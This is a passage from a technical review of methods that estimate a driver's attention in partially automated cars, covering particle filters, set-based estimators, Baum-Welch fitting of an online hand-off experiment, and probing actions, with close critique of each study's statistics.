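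The standard Kalman filter assumes that the state changes linearly and that errors follow a bell curve. It fails when the belief has two peaks. If a driver is either watching the road closely or absorbed in a film, the filter may wrongly estimate that they are half attentive.

A particle filter keeps a collection of guesses, called particles, about the person's attention. It moves each guess forward in time, gives more weight to guesses that made the latest observation likely, and periodically replaces the poor guesses with copies of the good ones. The collection can take any shape, including two separate clusters. The filter needs a probability for every observation, and it may lose track of the person's attention if no particle is close to the true state.

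The method has been useful just after a takeover. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* tracks four quantities: the driver's error in judging the distance to near vehicles, the same error for far vehicles, their sensitivity to fast-approaching objects, and the delay between deciding and acting. The filter keeps 20 guesses at these four values. It simulates the past half-second of driving under each guess, compares the results with what the car actually did, and uses the better guesses to predict the next three seconds.

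In a simulator experiment, 41 people each took over driving 32 times as their car approached roadworks. In a sample of 200 takeovers that ended in a collision, the filter predicted 80.5 percent of the collisions at least one second ahead, compared with 12 percent for a similar model without the four quantities and 19.5 percent for a forecast that assumed constant speed and direction.

These figures cannot show how often the filter would raise a false alarm, because they cover only cases that ended in a collision. By the paper's percentages, roughly 960 of the 1,312 takeovers in the experiment ended without one, and a warning system would have to issue no alert in most of those.

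The researchers also checked the estimates against eye tracking. When the filter inferred unusually poor distance judgement, the driver's eye movements were usually abnormal too, with an average match of over 75 percent. But any overlap in time counted as a match, and one of the criteria alone marked 35 percent of moments as unusual, so many matches would occur by chance. About half of the stretches of unusual eye movement did not match anything in the estimates. The link between the inferred quantities and the driver's real mental state is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

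Another practical limit is that the filter learns from how the person drives, so it has little data until they have taken control. It might help a car correct a bad takeover, but the car cannot use it beforehand to determine whether to hand over control.

### Ranges instead of probabilities

Every method so far requires someone to specify how likely each error is. Jeevanandam and Jain argue that designers rarely have enough data on one driver to do this. Their estimator needs only a bound on how large the errors can be, and it keeps the set of all states consistent with everything observed so far.

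As a made-up example with one quantity, suppose the estimator has narrowed a driver's workload to between 0.40 and 0.60, and that workload can change by at most 0.05 per step. The range for the next step is 0.35 to 0.65. The driver then switches off the automation, which the model associates with a workload above 0.50, so the range shrinks to 0.50 to 0.65. Finally, the driver rates their workload at 0.70. If ratings are off by at most 0.10, the true value lies between 0.60 and 0.80, which narrows the range to 0.60 to 0.65.

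If the driver had given a rating of 0.90, the set would have been empty. An empty set proves that at least one of the assumed limits is wrong, so the estimator falls back on a wider range and refits its model at the driver's next self-report. A Bayesian filter does not produce such a clear sign of error, because it rescales its probabilities to add up to 1 however unlikely the observation was. An engineer could still watch for observations to which the model had given very low probability.

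Jeevanandam and Jain tested the estimator on 20 people in a driving simulator with Level 3 automation. It estimated trust, perceived risk and workload from whether the driver was using the automation, recorded every second, and from ratings that drivers gave at some junctions while the car was stopped. The researchers fitted a separate model to the first part of each person's drive and tested it on the rest. They excluded two people who crashed. They also excluded three who never switched the automation on or off during the first part, because a model needs examples of switching to learn what leads to it.

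For 11 of the 14 people in the paper's table of results, the estimated set overlapped with at least 75 percent of their later ratings. This test is lenient because a larger set is more likely to overlap with a rating. One person's ratings always overlapped with a set that covered 38 percent of all possible states on average. Another's always overlapped with a set that covered only 0.4 percent, which is a much stronger result. Percentages such as 75 and 67 suggest that each person gave only a few ratings during the test.

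The comparison with a particle filter used a different task, predicting whether the driver would be using the automation some seconds later. The score is the chance that the method assigns a higher probability of use to a moment when the driver was using the automation than to one when they were not, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Seconds ahead | Set-based, mean | Particle filter, mean | Set-based, median | Particle filter, median |
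|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 45 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The set-based estimator has the higher mean score throughout, but the two estimators have about the same median at 15 and 30 seconds. Scores also varied widely between people, with standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.25, so a mean lead of 0.02 to 0.06 among so few people is weak evidence.

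Both methods do better further ahead, although forecasts usually get worse. This is probably because longer forecasts can only be scored on later parts of the drive, which may have been easier to predict. Jeevanandam and Jain instead credit the growing history of observations, but they also scored a baseline that ignores all new observations. Its forecast for any given second is the same at every horizon, yet its median score rose from 0.73 to 0.82 as the horizon lengthened.

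The particle filter may also have been at a disadvantage. The researchers used the largest error that the set-based method allowed as the standard deviation of the filter's bell curve. About 32 percent of the values in a bell curve lie more than one standard deviation from the mean, so the filter allowed for considerably larger errors than the set-based method did. A filter with errors fitted to the data might have performed as well as the set-based method.

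A range suits a designer who wants to guard against the worst case, since they can check whether any state in the set would be dangerous. It is less helpful for weighing downsides as Horvitz did, because it does not distinguish likely states from barely possible ones. Even to make the predictions above, Jeevanandam and Jain had to assume that all states in a simplified version of the set were equally likely. Applying the method to attention would raise a further difficulty, because asking drivers to rate their own attention is a prompt that may change it.

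### Attention as the driver's own choice

Drivers often decide to look away, and they may have reasons, but all these models treat a lapse in attention as something that happens to a person. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala, 2025) models a driver who divides their gaze between the road and a search task on an in-car screen.

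In this model, the driver keeps a belief about a hidden state, the position of the car while they are not looking at the road. The longer they look away, the less certain they become, and the less value they expect from continuing to drive without looking. Meanwhile, they make progress in searching the screen. The simulated driver looks back when the expected loss on the road outweighs the gain from continuing to search. One look does not restore full certainty, so the driver usually needs to watch the road for several moments before another glance at the screen is worthwhile.

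Jokinen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward, instead of writing rules for how long a glance should last. The program lost points for leaving the road or straying from the speed limit, and gained points for finishing the search. During training it sometimes had to drive without vision for up to five seconds, from which it learnt how many points it tends to lose by looking away. Lane-centring assistance reduces that loss, so the model predicts longer glances when the assistance is on.

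The researchers fitted the model to a simulator experiment, then tested it without further adjustment on 27,676 episodes of touchscreen use in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles. It correctly predicted that glances would be shorter at higher speeds and longer with lane-centring. Its predictions correlated very strongly with the six averages they compared (R² = 0.97), but the typical error was 1.7, presumably in seconds, which is large for a glance. The model overestimated glance length with the assistance on and underestimated it with the assistance off.

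One objection to such models is that almost any behaviour looks optimal if the modeller can choose the rewards. In this model, the researchers weighted driving five times as heavily as the search. The test on real roads partly answers the objection, because they could not tune the rewards to those results. However, the simulated roads have no pedestrians or other traffic, so a driver who learns there that looking away carries little risk has never met the rare events that make it dangerous.

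That may also describe the operator in Tempe. On her many earlier trips, looking down had probably had few consequences for her. In a model where attention drifts with a fixed probability, her long looks at the phone would be bad luck. If attention is instead modelled as a choice, those looks would follow from what she had learned on the job, and a remedy would have to change what she expected to happen when she looked away. Uber's later practice of reporting such looks to a supervisor changes that expectation, but a chime that only reminds the operator to watch the road may not.

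The takeover model with 20 particles also assumes that drivers pursue goals within human limits. However, it covers how they perceive and react once they are driving, but not how they decide where to look.

If attention is partly a choice, the transition probabilities in a POMDP depend on the road, the speed, what else the driver is doing and how much the driver trusts the car. They may also depend on the system's behaviour. Suppose engineers measure how often drivers stop paying attention, then build a car that reliably prompts them before anything difficult happens. Drivers who come to expect the prompt have less reason to watch the road until it comes. The measured probabilities would then be out of date, and the car would overestimate the attention of the drivers who trusted it most.

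## Fitting the model to data from a hand-off experiment

To use such a model, a car needs measured probabilities rather than invented ones. Pant and colleagues estimated theirs from an online game because the pandemic ruled out laboratory studies.

### The car game

Players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, watched a self-driving car from above as it drove along a straight one-way road. They could not steer it. A new object appeared every 10 seconds, and the car handled some of these by itself. For the others, the game drew a box around the object, and the player had four seconds to identify it by pressing one of three keys. During alternate 150-second stretches of the ten-minute game, arithmetic problems such as 67 − 59 also appeared as a distractor, and players had five seconds to solve each.

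The objects came in groups of three, and a hand-off question always accompanied the third. The player also got an attention question 10 seconds before the hand-off question, 20 seconds before it, or not at all, chosen at random. Every player went through all three conditions, with and without the arithmetic.

Because every group ended with a hand-off question, even a player who got no attention question had usually answered a question 30 seconds earlier. The experiment therefore compares gaps of 10, 20 and 30 seconds since the last question, and provides little evidence about drivers who have gone half an hour without one. Each player also got only about 20 hand-off questions, or roughly three for each combination of timing and distraction.

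### Speed and accuracy

The arithmetic made players slower and less accurate. An attention question 10 seconds before the hand-off question won back some of the lost time.

| Effect | Without | With | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, on response time | 1,807 ms | 2,171 ms | 0.72 |
| Arithmetic, on correct answers | 96.6% | 89.4% | 0.67 |
| Attention question 10 seconds earlier, on the response time of distracted players | 2,172 ms | 2,018 ms | 0.27 |

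(Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so it compares an effect with the ordinary variation between people. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.)

The speed-up of 154 ms is about two fifths of the time players lost to the arithmetic. At 44 mph, the speed of the car in Tempe, a car travels about three metres in that time. The reported test statistic implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 60 to 250 ms, so the effect is probably real but could be quite small. An attention question asked 20 seconds earlier had no significant effect on speed, and the timing of attention questions had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.80).

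Pant and colleagues attribute the lack of an effect on accuracy to the design, which allowed at most one question every 10 seconds. The experiment was also too small to show whether the attention question affected accuracy. If the question had restored two fifths of the lost accuracy, as it did for speed, the share of correct answers would have risen by about 3 percentage points. With about 130 answers from distracted players at each timing, the margin of error on that difference is around 7 points.

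The benefit also disappears when the comparison includes the stretches without arithmetic. Over both halves of the game, players took an average of 1,937 ms with an attention question 10 seconds earlier and 1,926 ms without one. If the halves count equally, these averages imply that the question slowed undistracted players by about 175 ms. Pant and colleagues report no significant effect on undistracted players, which they expected because those players were already attentive. But a slowdown of that size, if real, would be a drawback of questioning attentive drivers.

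Whether the effect of a question depends on distraction is therefore important, but the evidence that it does is weaker than the 154 ms result suggests. The test for this dependence gave p = 0.053, and the test for an overall effect of question timing on speed gave p = 0.03. Both p-values match a calculation without a correction that the researchers say they applied. With the correction, they are about 0.08 and 0.06. The direct comparison among distracted players gives stronger evidence, with p around 0.002, and would remain significant after adjusting for all six planned comparisons.

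### Discrepancies between the two versions

The work exists as a long technical report and a shorter published paper, which differ on the number of participants analyzed. The report gives 39 usable participants out of 56 but later mentions 40, and its statistical tests have the degrees of freedom for 40. The published paper gives 39 throughout. One participant makes little difference, but the analysis leaves out around 30 percent of them, which is a bigger concern. If those left out were the least attentive, the results describe an unusually attentive group.

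In the published version, Pant and colleagues give the 154 ms speed-up a Cohen's d of 0.67 and call it large, but in the report they give 0.27 and call it small. The report lists 0.67 as the effect of arithmetic on accuracy. The 0.27 must be correct, because the standard deviations were 533 and 555 ms, and 154 divided by about 544 is 0.28. The report also seems to have two effect sizes swapped, because it describes the effect of arithmetic on speed as small and that of question timing as large, although the test statistics were 69 and 3.7, respectively.

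### How the Baum-Welch algorithm works

Nobody observed the players' attentional states, so the model's probabilities cannot be calculated from the averages above. If the states were known, estimating the probabilities would only require counting. For instance, the chance of drifting out of attention would be the share of attentive steps followed by an inattentive one. The Baum-Welch algorithm instead estimates how probable each state was at each step, counts those probabilities as fractions of a step, uses the counts to re-estimate the model's probabilities, and repeats.

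Pant and colleagues used a version that Koenig and Simmons developed in *Unsupervised Learning of Probabilistic Models for Robot Navigation* (1996) for an office delivery robot that could never determine its location in a building with certainty. This version has six steps.

1. Guess every transition and observation probability in the model.
2. Work forwards through the record, calculating the belief at each moment from the observations so far.
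3. Work backwards from the end, calculating how likely the later observations would be from each possible state.
4. Combine the two to get the probability of each state, and of each move between states, given the whole record.
5. Use these probabilities as counts to estimate new transition and observation probabilities.
6. Return to step 2 with the new values, and stop when the fit no longer improves.

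The backward pass is useful because later events can provide evidence about an earlier state. In Koenig and Simmons's example, a robot that moves forward three metres and then detects a wall was probably three metres from the end of the corridor before it moved. Similarly, a missed question makes it more likely that the driver's attention had dropped some seconds earlier.

The new estimates in step 5 are

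P(s′ | s, a) = expected moves from s to s′ under action a / expected steps in s under action a,

P(o | s) = expected steps in s with observation o / expected steps in s.

We can illustrate one round with the invented numbers from the previous section, which were 0.70 for starting out attentive, 0.10 for drifting away, 0.05 for returning, and 0.8 or 0.4 for a quick answer. Suppose the car asks two questions and the driver answers only the first one quickly. Four histories could explain these answers, because the driver may have been attentive or inattentive at each question.

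| State at first question | State at second question | Probability of this history and both results | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | Attentive | 0.1008 | 49% |
| Attentive | Inattentive | 0.0336 | 16% |
| Inattentive | Attentive | 0.0012 | 1% |
| Inattentive | Inattentive | 0.0684 | 34% |

Histories in which the driver was attentive at the first question make up about 66 percent of the total, and those in which the driver then drifted away make up 16 percent. The new estimate of the chance of drifting is therefore 16/66, or about 0.25. After the algorithm updates the other probabilities in the same way, the model's likelihood (the probability it assigns to the two results) rises from 0.20 to 0.26. A record of 250 steps has far too many possible histories to list, but the forward and backward passes compute the same totals without listing them.

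Two results are too few to learn from. They would perfectly fit a model in which every driver starts attentive, always answers quickly while attentive, then always becomes inattentive and never answers quickly again. Koenig and Simmons reduced the risk of such overfitting by leaving some probabilities fixed, forcing others to be equal, and mixing the initial guess into each new estimate.

The algorithm also has no guarantee of finding the best model. Each round improves the fit or leaves it the same, like a walker who only ever goes uphill, and it may stop on a minor peak. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for the Baum-Welch Algorithm* (2015) notes that the method often works well in practice despite this. The usual precaution is to run it from many starting points. *Maximum likelihood estimation of hidden Markov models for continuous longitudinal data* (2021) calls this necessary,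 because the likelihood typically has several peaks. (A hidden Markov model has hidden states, transitions and observations like a POMDP, but no actions or rewards.)

### What the starting values built in

Pant and colleagues based their initial guess on the results of the experiment. In it, inattentive players were more likely to answer late or wrongly, and a question was more likely to make an inattentive player attentive than to leave them inattentive. They then fitted a single model to data from several players.

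In the fitted model, players in the low (inattentive) state are much more likely than those in the high (attentive) state to let the first 1.33 seconds pass without answering. This agrees with the initial guess, which could mean either that the data support the guess or that the algorithm converged to the nearest local maximum. The algorithm also cannot change any probability that starts at exactly 0 or 1.

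Koenig and Simmons found that their results depended little on the starting probabilities. However, their hidden states were a robot's positions in corridors of known layout, and its sensors detected walls and openings. Nothing comparable defines a player's two attentional states, so the finding may not carry over.

### Better than random models

To check the fit, the team calculated the model's likelihood on 250 steps of data and compared it with the likelihoods of ten models that had the same structure but random probabilities. They did this for versions that divide the four seconds allowed for an answer into one, two, three or four steps. A likelihood ratio above 1 favours the fitted model.

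| Steps per question | Ratio to the average random model | Ratio to the best random model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6 | 34.4 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 17.9 | 6.5 |

The one-step version has the highest likelihood, partly because it doesn't have to predict when in the four seconds the answer came. Pant and colleagues chose the three-step version for their later simulations because a car that can update its belief only every four seconds cannot react quickly.

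Beating random models is a weak test, because most sets of random probabilities describe no plausible person, and some would make attentive players answer worse than inattentive ones. The margins are also small. With three steps per question, 250 steps cover about five and a half minutes of play and some 18 questions. A model that gave each of 18 answers a probability of 0.6 would beat one that gave each 0.5 by a factor of about 27, whereas the fitted model beat the best of ten random models by a factor of only 4.6. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that their informed starting values may explain part of this lead. Neither version of the paper states that the 250 steps were separate from the data used for fitting.

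A model with only one attentional state and a model in which questions don't change attention would have been more informative comparisons. If the full model did no better than these on data from players not used to fit it, there would be little reason to believe in its hidden states or in the effect of questions on them. Running Baum-Welch again from each of the ten random models would also have shown whether the result depended on the initial guess.

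The researchers knew exactly when the game showed the arithmetic, so an even simpler check would have been whether the probability the model assigned to the low state rose when the arithmetic appeared and fell when it went away.

### Inattention or slowness

The algorithm finds two groups of steps with different patterns of answers, and a researcher then labels one group "inattentive". Swapping the labels would not change the fit. The "inattentive" state could represent a player who has stopped watching the road, or one who sees the question at once but finishes a sum before answering.

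The averages suggest that slowness played a large part. Suppose that a lapse of attention means pressing one of the three keys at random, and that players never lapse when they have no arithmetic to do. Accuracy would then fall from 96.6 to 89.4 percent if about 11 percent of answers were guesses. Even if every guess took the full four seconds, the average response time would rise by only about 250 ms, but the arithmetic added 364 ms. So at least some of the slowing must have come from answers that were not guesses.

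Psychologists have models that treat the two separately. In a drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. Someone who wants more evidence is slower but more accurate. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) combines this with hidden switching between an "engaged" state and a "lapsed" state, in which the evidence favours neither answer and the person guesses. *Shared hidden-factor information framework for multiple behavioral tasks* (2026) also lets the chance of switching depend on known conditions, which for this game could include whether the arithmetic is on the screen. The standard drift-diffusion model handles only two answers, so a game with three keys would need an extension.

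Evidence that doesn't depend on pressing keys would help too. *A hidden Markov model for unsupervised EEG-based tracking of auditory attention* (2026) describes a model with the same two states, attentive and inattentive, but its only observation is a score calculated from brain activity in each time window. Such a signal could show what happens between questions, when the game recorded nothing, though the measurement problems of EEG would remain.

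Attention is also the only thing about the player that the model carries over from one question to the next, so it can explain why a recent question speeds up the next answer only by a rise in attention. But a player who pressed a key 10 seconds ago may remember which key means what, or still have a finger in place. Since the high state combines faster answers with more correct ones, the model also predicts better accuracy after a recent question, which the experiment did not find. This is a reason for caution about the accuracy gains that the team later obtained by simulating players with the fitted model.

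### Can the data identify the states?

A model can fit the observations well and still infer the wrong hidden states. In *The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models*, Pham, Le and colleagues (2026) study how errors in fitting the observations translate into errors about the hidden states. When two states produce similar observations, models with very different transition probabilities can fit almost equally well. Their own results concern measurements that follow bell curves. For two states and observations that fall into categories, as in the car game, they cite Abraham and others, who show that more data is needed as the states become harder to tell apart.

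The states are hard to tell apart in the car game. With three steps per question, the middle step runs from 1.33 to 2.67 seconds. The average answers with and without arithmetic both fall inside it, as do the averages with and without an attention question. The model can detect these differences only when answers move into a neighbouring step.

Nor is it clear that there are two states. Pant and colleagues assumed two, but Zheng, Wu and Lin (2018), in *POMDP Model Learning for Human Robot Collaboration*, let data from a driver-assistance test-bed determine the number. Another approach is to fit models of different sizes and penalise the larger ones. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), for example, is

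AIC = −2 log(likelihood) + 2 × number of parameters,

and the model with the lowest value wins. On this scale, an improvement in likelihood by a factor of 4.6 would justify one extra parameter but not two, and an extra state needs several.

These methods can also find too many states. In *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017), Pohle, Langrock and colleagues simulated two-state processes with complications that the fitted models left out, such as outliers or differences between individuals. AIC and similar criteria often selected models with extra states, which captured these complications but had no meaning of their own. They doubt that any formal rule can reliably choose the number of states, and advise researchers to consider the criteria alongside the purpose of the study and their knowledge of the subject.

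### Differences between players

If some people are slower than others, a model fitted to everyone at once may use its low state for slow people instead of lapses. This is a concern in the car game, where players' average response times without arithmetic had a standard deviation of 449 ms, more than the 364 ms that the arithmetic added. If those averages roughly follow a bell curve, about one undistracted player in five was slower than the average distracted player. Some of this spread is chance, because each average comes from only a few answers. Even so, a car using this model could mistake a slow, careful driver for an inattentive one and question them constantly.

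Pooling data across participants is common. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) fitted a similar model of people's trust in a robot to 588 records from 196 participants, explicitly assuming that one model could represent them all. Pant and colleagues had ten minutes of play per person, which is hardly enough to fit a separate model for each player.

Drivers also differ in how readily they look away from the road. In a simulator study described in Texas A&M Engineering's *why focus changes when it matters most* (2026), Lekhapriya Dheeraj Kashyap and her collaborators tracked drivers' eyes while an in-car system competed for their attention. Some drivers barely looked away, while others kept working on the secondary task even when it was very distracting. The researchers found these differences stable enough to measure. The model may therefore need different transition probabilities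 for different people, as well as different response times.

The car game could not have measured how often people choose to stop paying attention, because the researchers decided when the arithmetic appeared. If the model's low state did follow the arithmetic, a player would change state about once every 112 steps because the distractor switched on or off every 150 seconds. A car would have to learn the real rate from its own driver. It could also learn the driver's usual response time over many trips, but only if the driver was attentive on enough of them to give a fair baseline.

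## Using prompts to find out whether someone is attentive

When a driver is only supervising, the car has little evidence of whether they are paying attention, because their hands and feet may do nothing for minutes at a time. One remedy is for the system to do something that attentive and inattentive people would probably react to differently, and then observe the reaction. Engineers call this active information gathering, or probing, as opposed to passive estimation, in which the system only watches.

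### Choosing an action for what it reveals

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, applied the idea to a self-driving car that meets a car with a human driver. The self-driving car can measure where both cars are and how fast they are moving. It cannot observe the other driver's hidden state φ, which is either attentive or distracted. After each action it updates its belief:

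new b(φ) ∝ b(φ) × P(h | x, r, φ).

Here x is the physical situation, r is what the robot car did, and h is what the human driver did in response. The sign ∝ means the car then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the Bayesian update described earlier, but without the transition step, because Sadigh and colleagues assume φ stays the same throughout the encounter.

To compare possible actions, the car also needs a measure of how uncertain it is. The usual one is entropy,

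H(b) = −Σ b(φ) log b(φ),

where the sum runs over the possible states. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. For two states, entropy is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when the system is certain. The information gain of an action is the amount by which the system expects entropy to fall once it has seen the response.

In the invented example used earlier, the system predicted that the driver was attentive with probability 0.645, which has an entropy of 0.94 bits. Asking a question would lower the entropy by 0.12 bits on average, to 0.82. A camera reading would lower it slightly more, by 0.14 bits on average, without interrupting the driver. A single response can still leave the system less certain than before. If the driver doesn't answer quickly, the probability falls to 0.38, which is closer to 0.5 than 0.645 was.

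A car that cared only about information might learn how another driver reacts by nearly hitting them. Sadigh and colleagues therefore add a second term to the reward for each step:

reward = H(b before) − H(b after) + λ × (reward for the driving task).

The driving term penalises collisions, among other things, and the weight λ sets how much it counts. The researchers chose λ by trial.

Before the car acts, it must also predict how each kind of driver would react. The team recorded people driving in a simulator and estimated how much weight they gave to staying in lane, keeping up speed and avoiding other cars. To model a distracted driver, they lowered the weight on avoiding other cars. In the model, drivers usually choose actions that score well under these weights, and worse actions are exponentially less likely. The car uses the model to simulate reactions a few steps ahead, selects the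 best sequence of its own actions, and plans again at the next step.

The model treats a distracted driver as someone who knows what the robot car is about to do but cares less about hitting it. Real distracted drivers do care, but may not have seen the other car. Both might fail to slow down, so the model can still predict the first reaction reasonably well. However, it cannot represent a real driver who looks up at the sound of a horn and brakes hard.

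### Inching into an intersection

In one scenario, the two cars meet at an intersection. A passive car stays where it is, which gives the other driver no reason to slow down. The car learns little because attentive and distracted drivers then behave much alike. When the probing car inches forward, an attentive driver slows to stay safe, while a distracted one keeps going. The car uses this response to update its belief about whether the driver is attentive.

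The driving term then influences what the car does. When the human driver was distracted, the car stopped inching forward and backed up to make room. The researchers had not programmed this manoeuvre; it resulted from optimising the objective. In two other tests, set on a highway, the car edged towards the other driver's lane or braked lightly in front of them.

In simulation, probing gave the car a more accurate belief about the driver than passive estimation did in every scenario, and passive estimation sometimes led to the wrong conclusion. But the simulated drivers followed exactly the model that the car used to interpret them, so these results show that the method works when that model is right.

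The user study is a better test. Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove against both the probing car and the passive one in a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers asked them to watch the road and avoid collisions in the attentive condition, and to play a game on a phone in the distracted condition. Averaged over both kinds of car, the probability assigned to "attentive" was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Probing raised the probability for attentive drivers and lowered it for distracted ones, and the statistical evidence for the difference was extremely strong (F = 1,444.8).

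That figure is suspiciously large. It would be hard to get from eight people unless the analysis counted every moment of every drive as separate evidence, and successive moments of one drive are nearly identical. The study does show a consistent pattern across the three scenarios, but it can't establish how often the method would misjudge a new driver.

The study has limited implications for shared control because the driver being tested was in another car. That driver was steering and braking all the time, and had a good reason to react when a car moved into their path. A car could test its own supervising driver this way only by making a small driving error and waiting for a correction, which would be most dangerous with an inattentive driver. A question on a screen is safer, but the answer has less to do with driving.

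The other limitation is that the method assumes attention does not change. This was roughly true in the study, since distracted participants had the phone game to play throughout. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that a person's state might change during an encounter, and that the robot might cause the change, for example if a defensive driver becomes more aggressive when the car probes them. They also had not tested whether people would accept being probed.

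### What a probe costs

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi et al., 2018) reports that probing can make driving more efficient as well as improve the estimate. Later work suggests that this depends on which probes the system chooses. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2026) simulates a robot and a person who take turns preparing a meal. The robot must work out which of 30 recipes the person has in mind, and many of the recipes share early steps.

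A meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake. A robot using an adapted version of the 2016 method added 7.02 unnecessary steps, because it often chose a very specific action to find out the recipe quickly. In a demonstration with a real robot, it fetched an onion while its partner was making a kale and tomato smoothie. The new planner added only 0.70 steps. It favours actions that would be useful for many recipes, such as collecting water, until the person has to do something that reveals the recipe.

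A robot that estimated attention passively, making no deliberate attempt to provoke revealing actions, added 11.0 steps, more than either method that probed. A good probe should be useful in itself. For example, a car might ask about something the driver will soon need to know anyway. The evidence for the planner is still thin, since the simulated partners followed set recipes and one of the researchers played the human partner in the two demonstrations with a real robot.

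Probing can also be unsafe, and several recent papers build a limit on risk into the plan. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) chooses manoeuvres that minimise the expected remaining entropy, subject to a limit on conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. *Safe Robot Planning Through Reachability Analysis of Human Behaviors* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate research paper, returns to the intersection with an attentive or distracted driver. Its method uses the current belief to estimate where the human's car could go, and plans probes that stay safe with a stated probability. Wang reports that the method was faster and more accurate than passive estimation.

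*When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) uses a single measure of the car's confidence in its belief about the human driver to set both how much the car probes and how wide a safety margin it keeps. As confidence grows, the car gradually probes less and drives less cautiously, rather than switching modes at a fixed threshold. In simulated lane merges and intersections without traffic lights, this approach had the highest success rate and the fewest collisions of the methods compared. The simulations involved only two cars and assumed that the human trait being estimated stayed the same during the encounter. If a driver's attention lapsed after the car had become confident, the car would already be probing less and keeping a narrower margin.

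When there are several people to assess, a robot also has to decide whom to probe. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adds up the expected information gain over everyone the robot can see. The robot then tends to approach people it is still uncertain about, because it has little left to learn about the others. In this work, the robot estimates personality rather than attention, based on how people move through a crowd.

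In simulation, probing reduced the error in the personality estimates by 29.2 percent and the remaining entropy by 79.9 percent. Probing helped most when few people were around. In one setting with a single person, it cut the error from 3.46 to 1.67. In a crowd of 100, it cut the error only from 2.13 to 1.85, because people in a dense crowd constantly react to one another even without probing.

The results with real people were more modest. Twenty participants each steered a figure through a simulated crowd, and the robot sorted 14 of them (70 percent) correctly into two personality types. Assigning everyone to the more common type would have been right for 11 (55 percent), three fewer. Eighty percent of participants said that no other figure had behaved unacceptably, but the researchers had made the robot less assertive for this test.

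Probing someone's attention may well change it, so their response may not show how attentive they were before the probe. This is less of a problem when a robot probes someone's goals or personality, which are unlikely to change because it fetches some water or walks past.

### When the question wakes the driver

Take again the belief of 0.645 that the driver is attentive, and suppose that the system asks a question. As before, an attentive person answers quickly with probability 0.8 and an inattentive one with probability 0.4. Now suppose also that the question wakes 60 percent of inattentive people before they answer. The probability that the driver is attentive rises as soon as the question appears:

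0.645 + 0.6 × 0.355 = 0.858.

A quick answer then arrives. The probability that the driver is attentive now is

(0.8 × 0.858) / (0.8 × 0.858 + 0.4 × 0.142) ≈ 0.92.

The probability that the driver was attentive before the question is a different quantity. Someone who was inattentive at that point had a 0.6 chance of waking, and then answered as an attentive person would. Their overall chance of a quick answer was 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. So the probability of earlier attention is

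(0.8 × 0.645) / (0.8 × 0.645 + 0.64 × 0.355) ≈ 0.69.

A system that ignores the waking effect estimates 0.78, as in the earlier example. This is too low for the driver's attention now and too high for their attention before the question.

| What the system estimates | After a quick answer | After no quick answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, ignoring the waking effect | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Attention before the question | 0.69 | 0.50 |
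| Attention now | 0.92 | 0.67 |

In the right-hand column, the estimate of present attention ends up slightly above 0.645 even when no quick answer comes, because the example assumes that 60 percent of inattentive people become attentive whether or not they then answer quickly. If some people never noticed the question, and so neither became attentive nor answered, silence would be stronger evidence of inattention.

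In general, the better a prompt is at waking people, the less their answers reveal about how attentive they were beforehand. If a prompt woke everyone, their answers would give no evidence of their earlier attention. Attentive people are twice as likely as inattentive ones to answer quickly without the waking effect but only 1.25 times as likely with it, which reduces the information gain about earlier attention from 0.12 bits to 0.02.

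The right estimate to use depends on the decision. If the driver must read a sign in the next two seconds, the car should use the 0.92. The 0.69 is more relevant to deciding whether the driver can go unprompted for the next ten minutes, because it describes how attentive the driver was without a prompt. How long the 0.92 remains valid depends on how quickly the effect of a prompt fades.

The waking effect is also a problem for a planner that seeks information gain. In the example, asking the question lowers the entropy of present attention by about 0.41 bits on average, of which 0.35 bits come from waking the driver and only 0.06 from the answer. A planner rewarded for lower entropy would therefore ask questions mainly because they wake the driver. It would also be rewarded as much for being certain that the driver was asleep as for being certain that they were awake, because entropy measures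 only how uncertain the system is. If the aim is an attentive driver, the task term has to reward attention directly.

The 60 percent figure is invented, and a real system could not determine it by counting answers. About 74 percent of answers in the example are quick, but the same share would be quick if 85.8 percent of people had been attentive all along and the question had made nobody else attentive. Researchers need evidence of attention that doesn't come from the prompt to tell the two cases apart.

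### Revealed and induced attention

Feng describes the same problem as separating revealed from induced behaviour. Attention is revealed if it was present before the prompt and induced if the prompt produced it. A driver approaching roadworks may look at the blocked lane spontaneously, because the car told them to look ahead, or to find the answer to a question. A camera records the same gaze in all three cases. Software that predicts where drivers look could remain accurate while its output became weaker evidence that they understand the road.

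Feng suggests that researchers may only need to refit or recalibrate existing models once a car starts talking to its driver. A model needs a record of earlier prompts if that record accounts for differences in drivers' responses that the other data don't explain. It is harder to tell whether induced attention is useful. Feng cites a test-track study in which conversation changed how sleepy the drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but the reported analysis left open whether they also took over control better.

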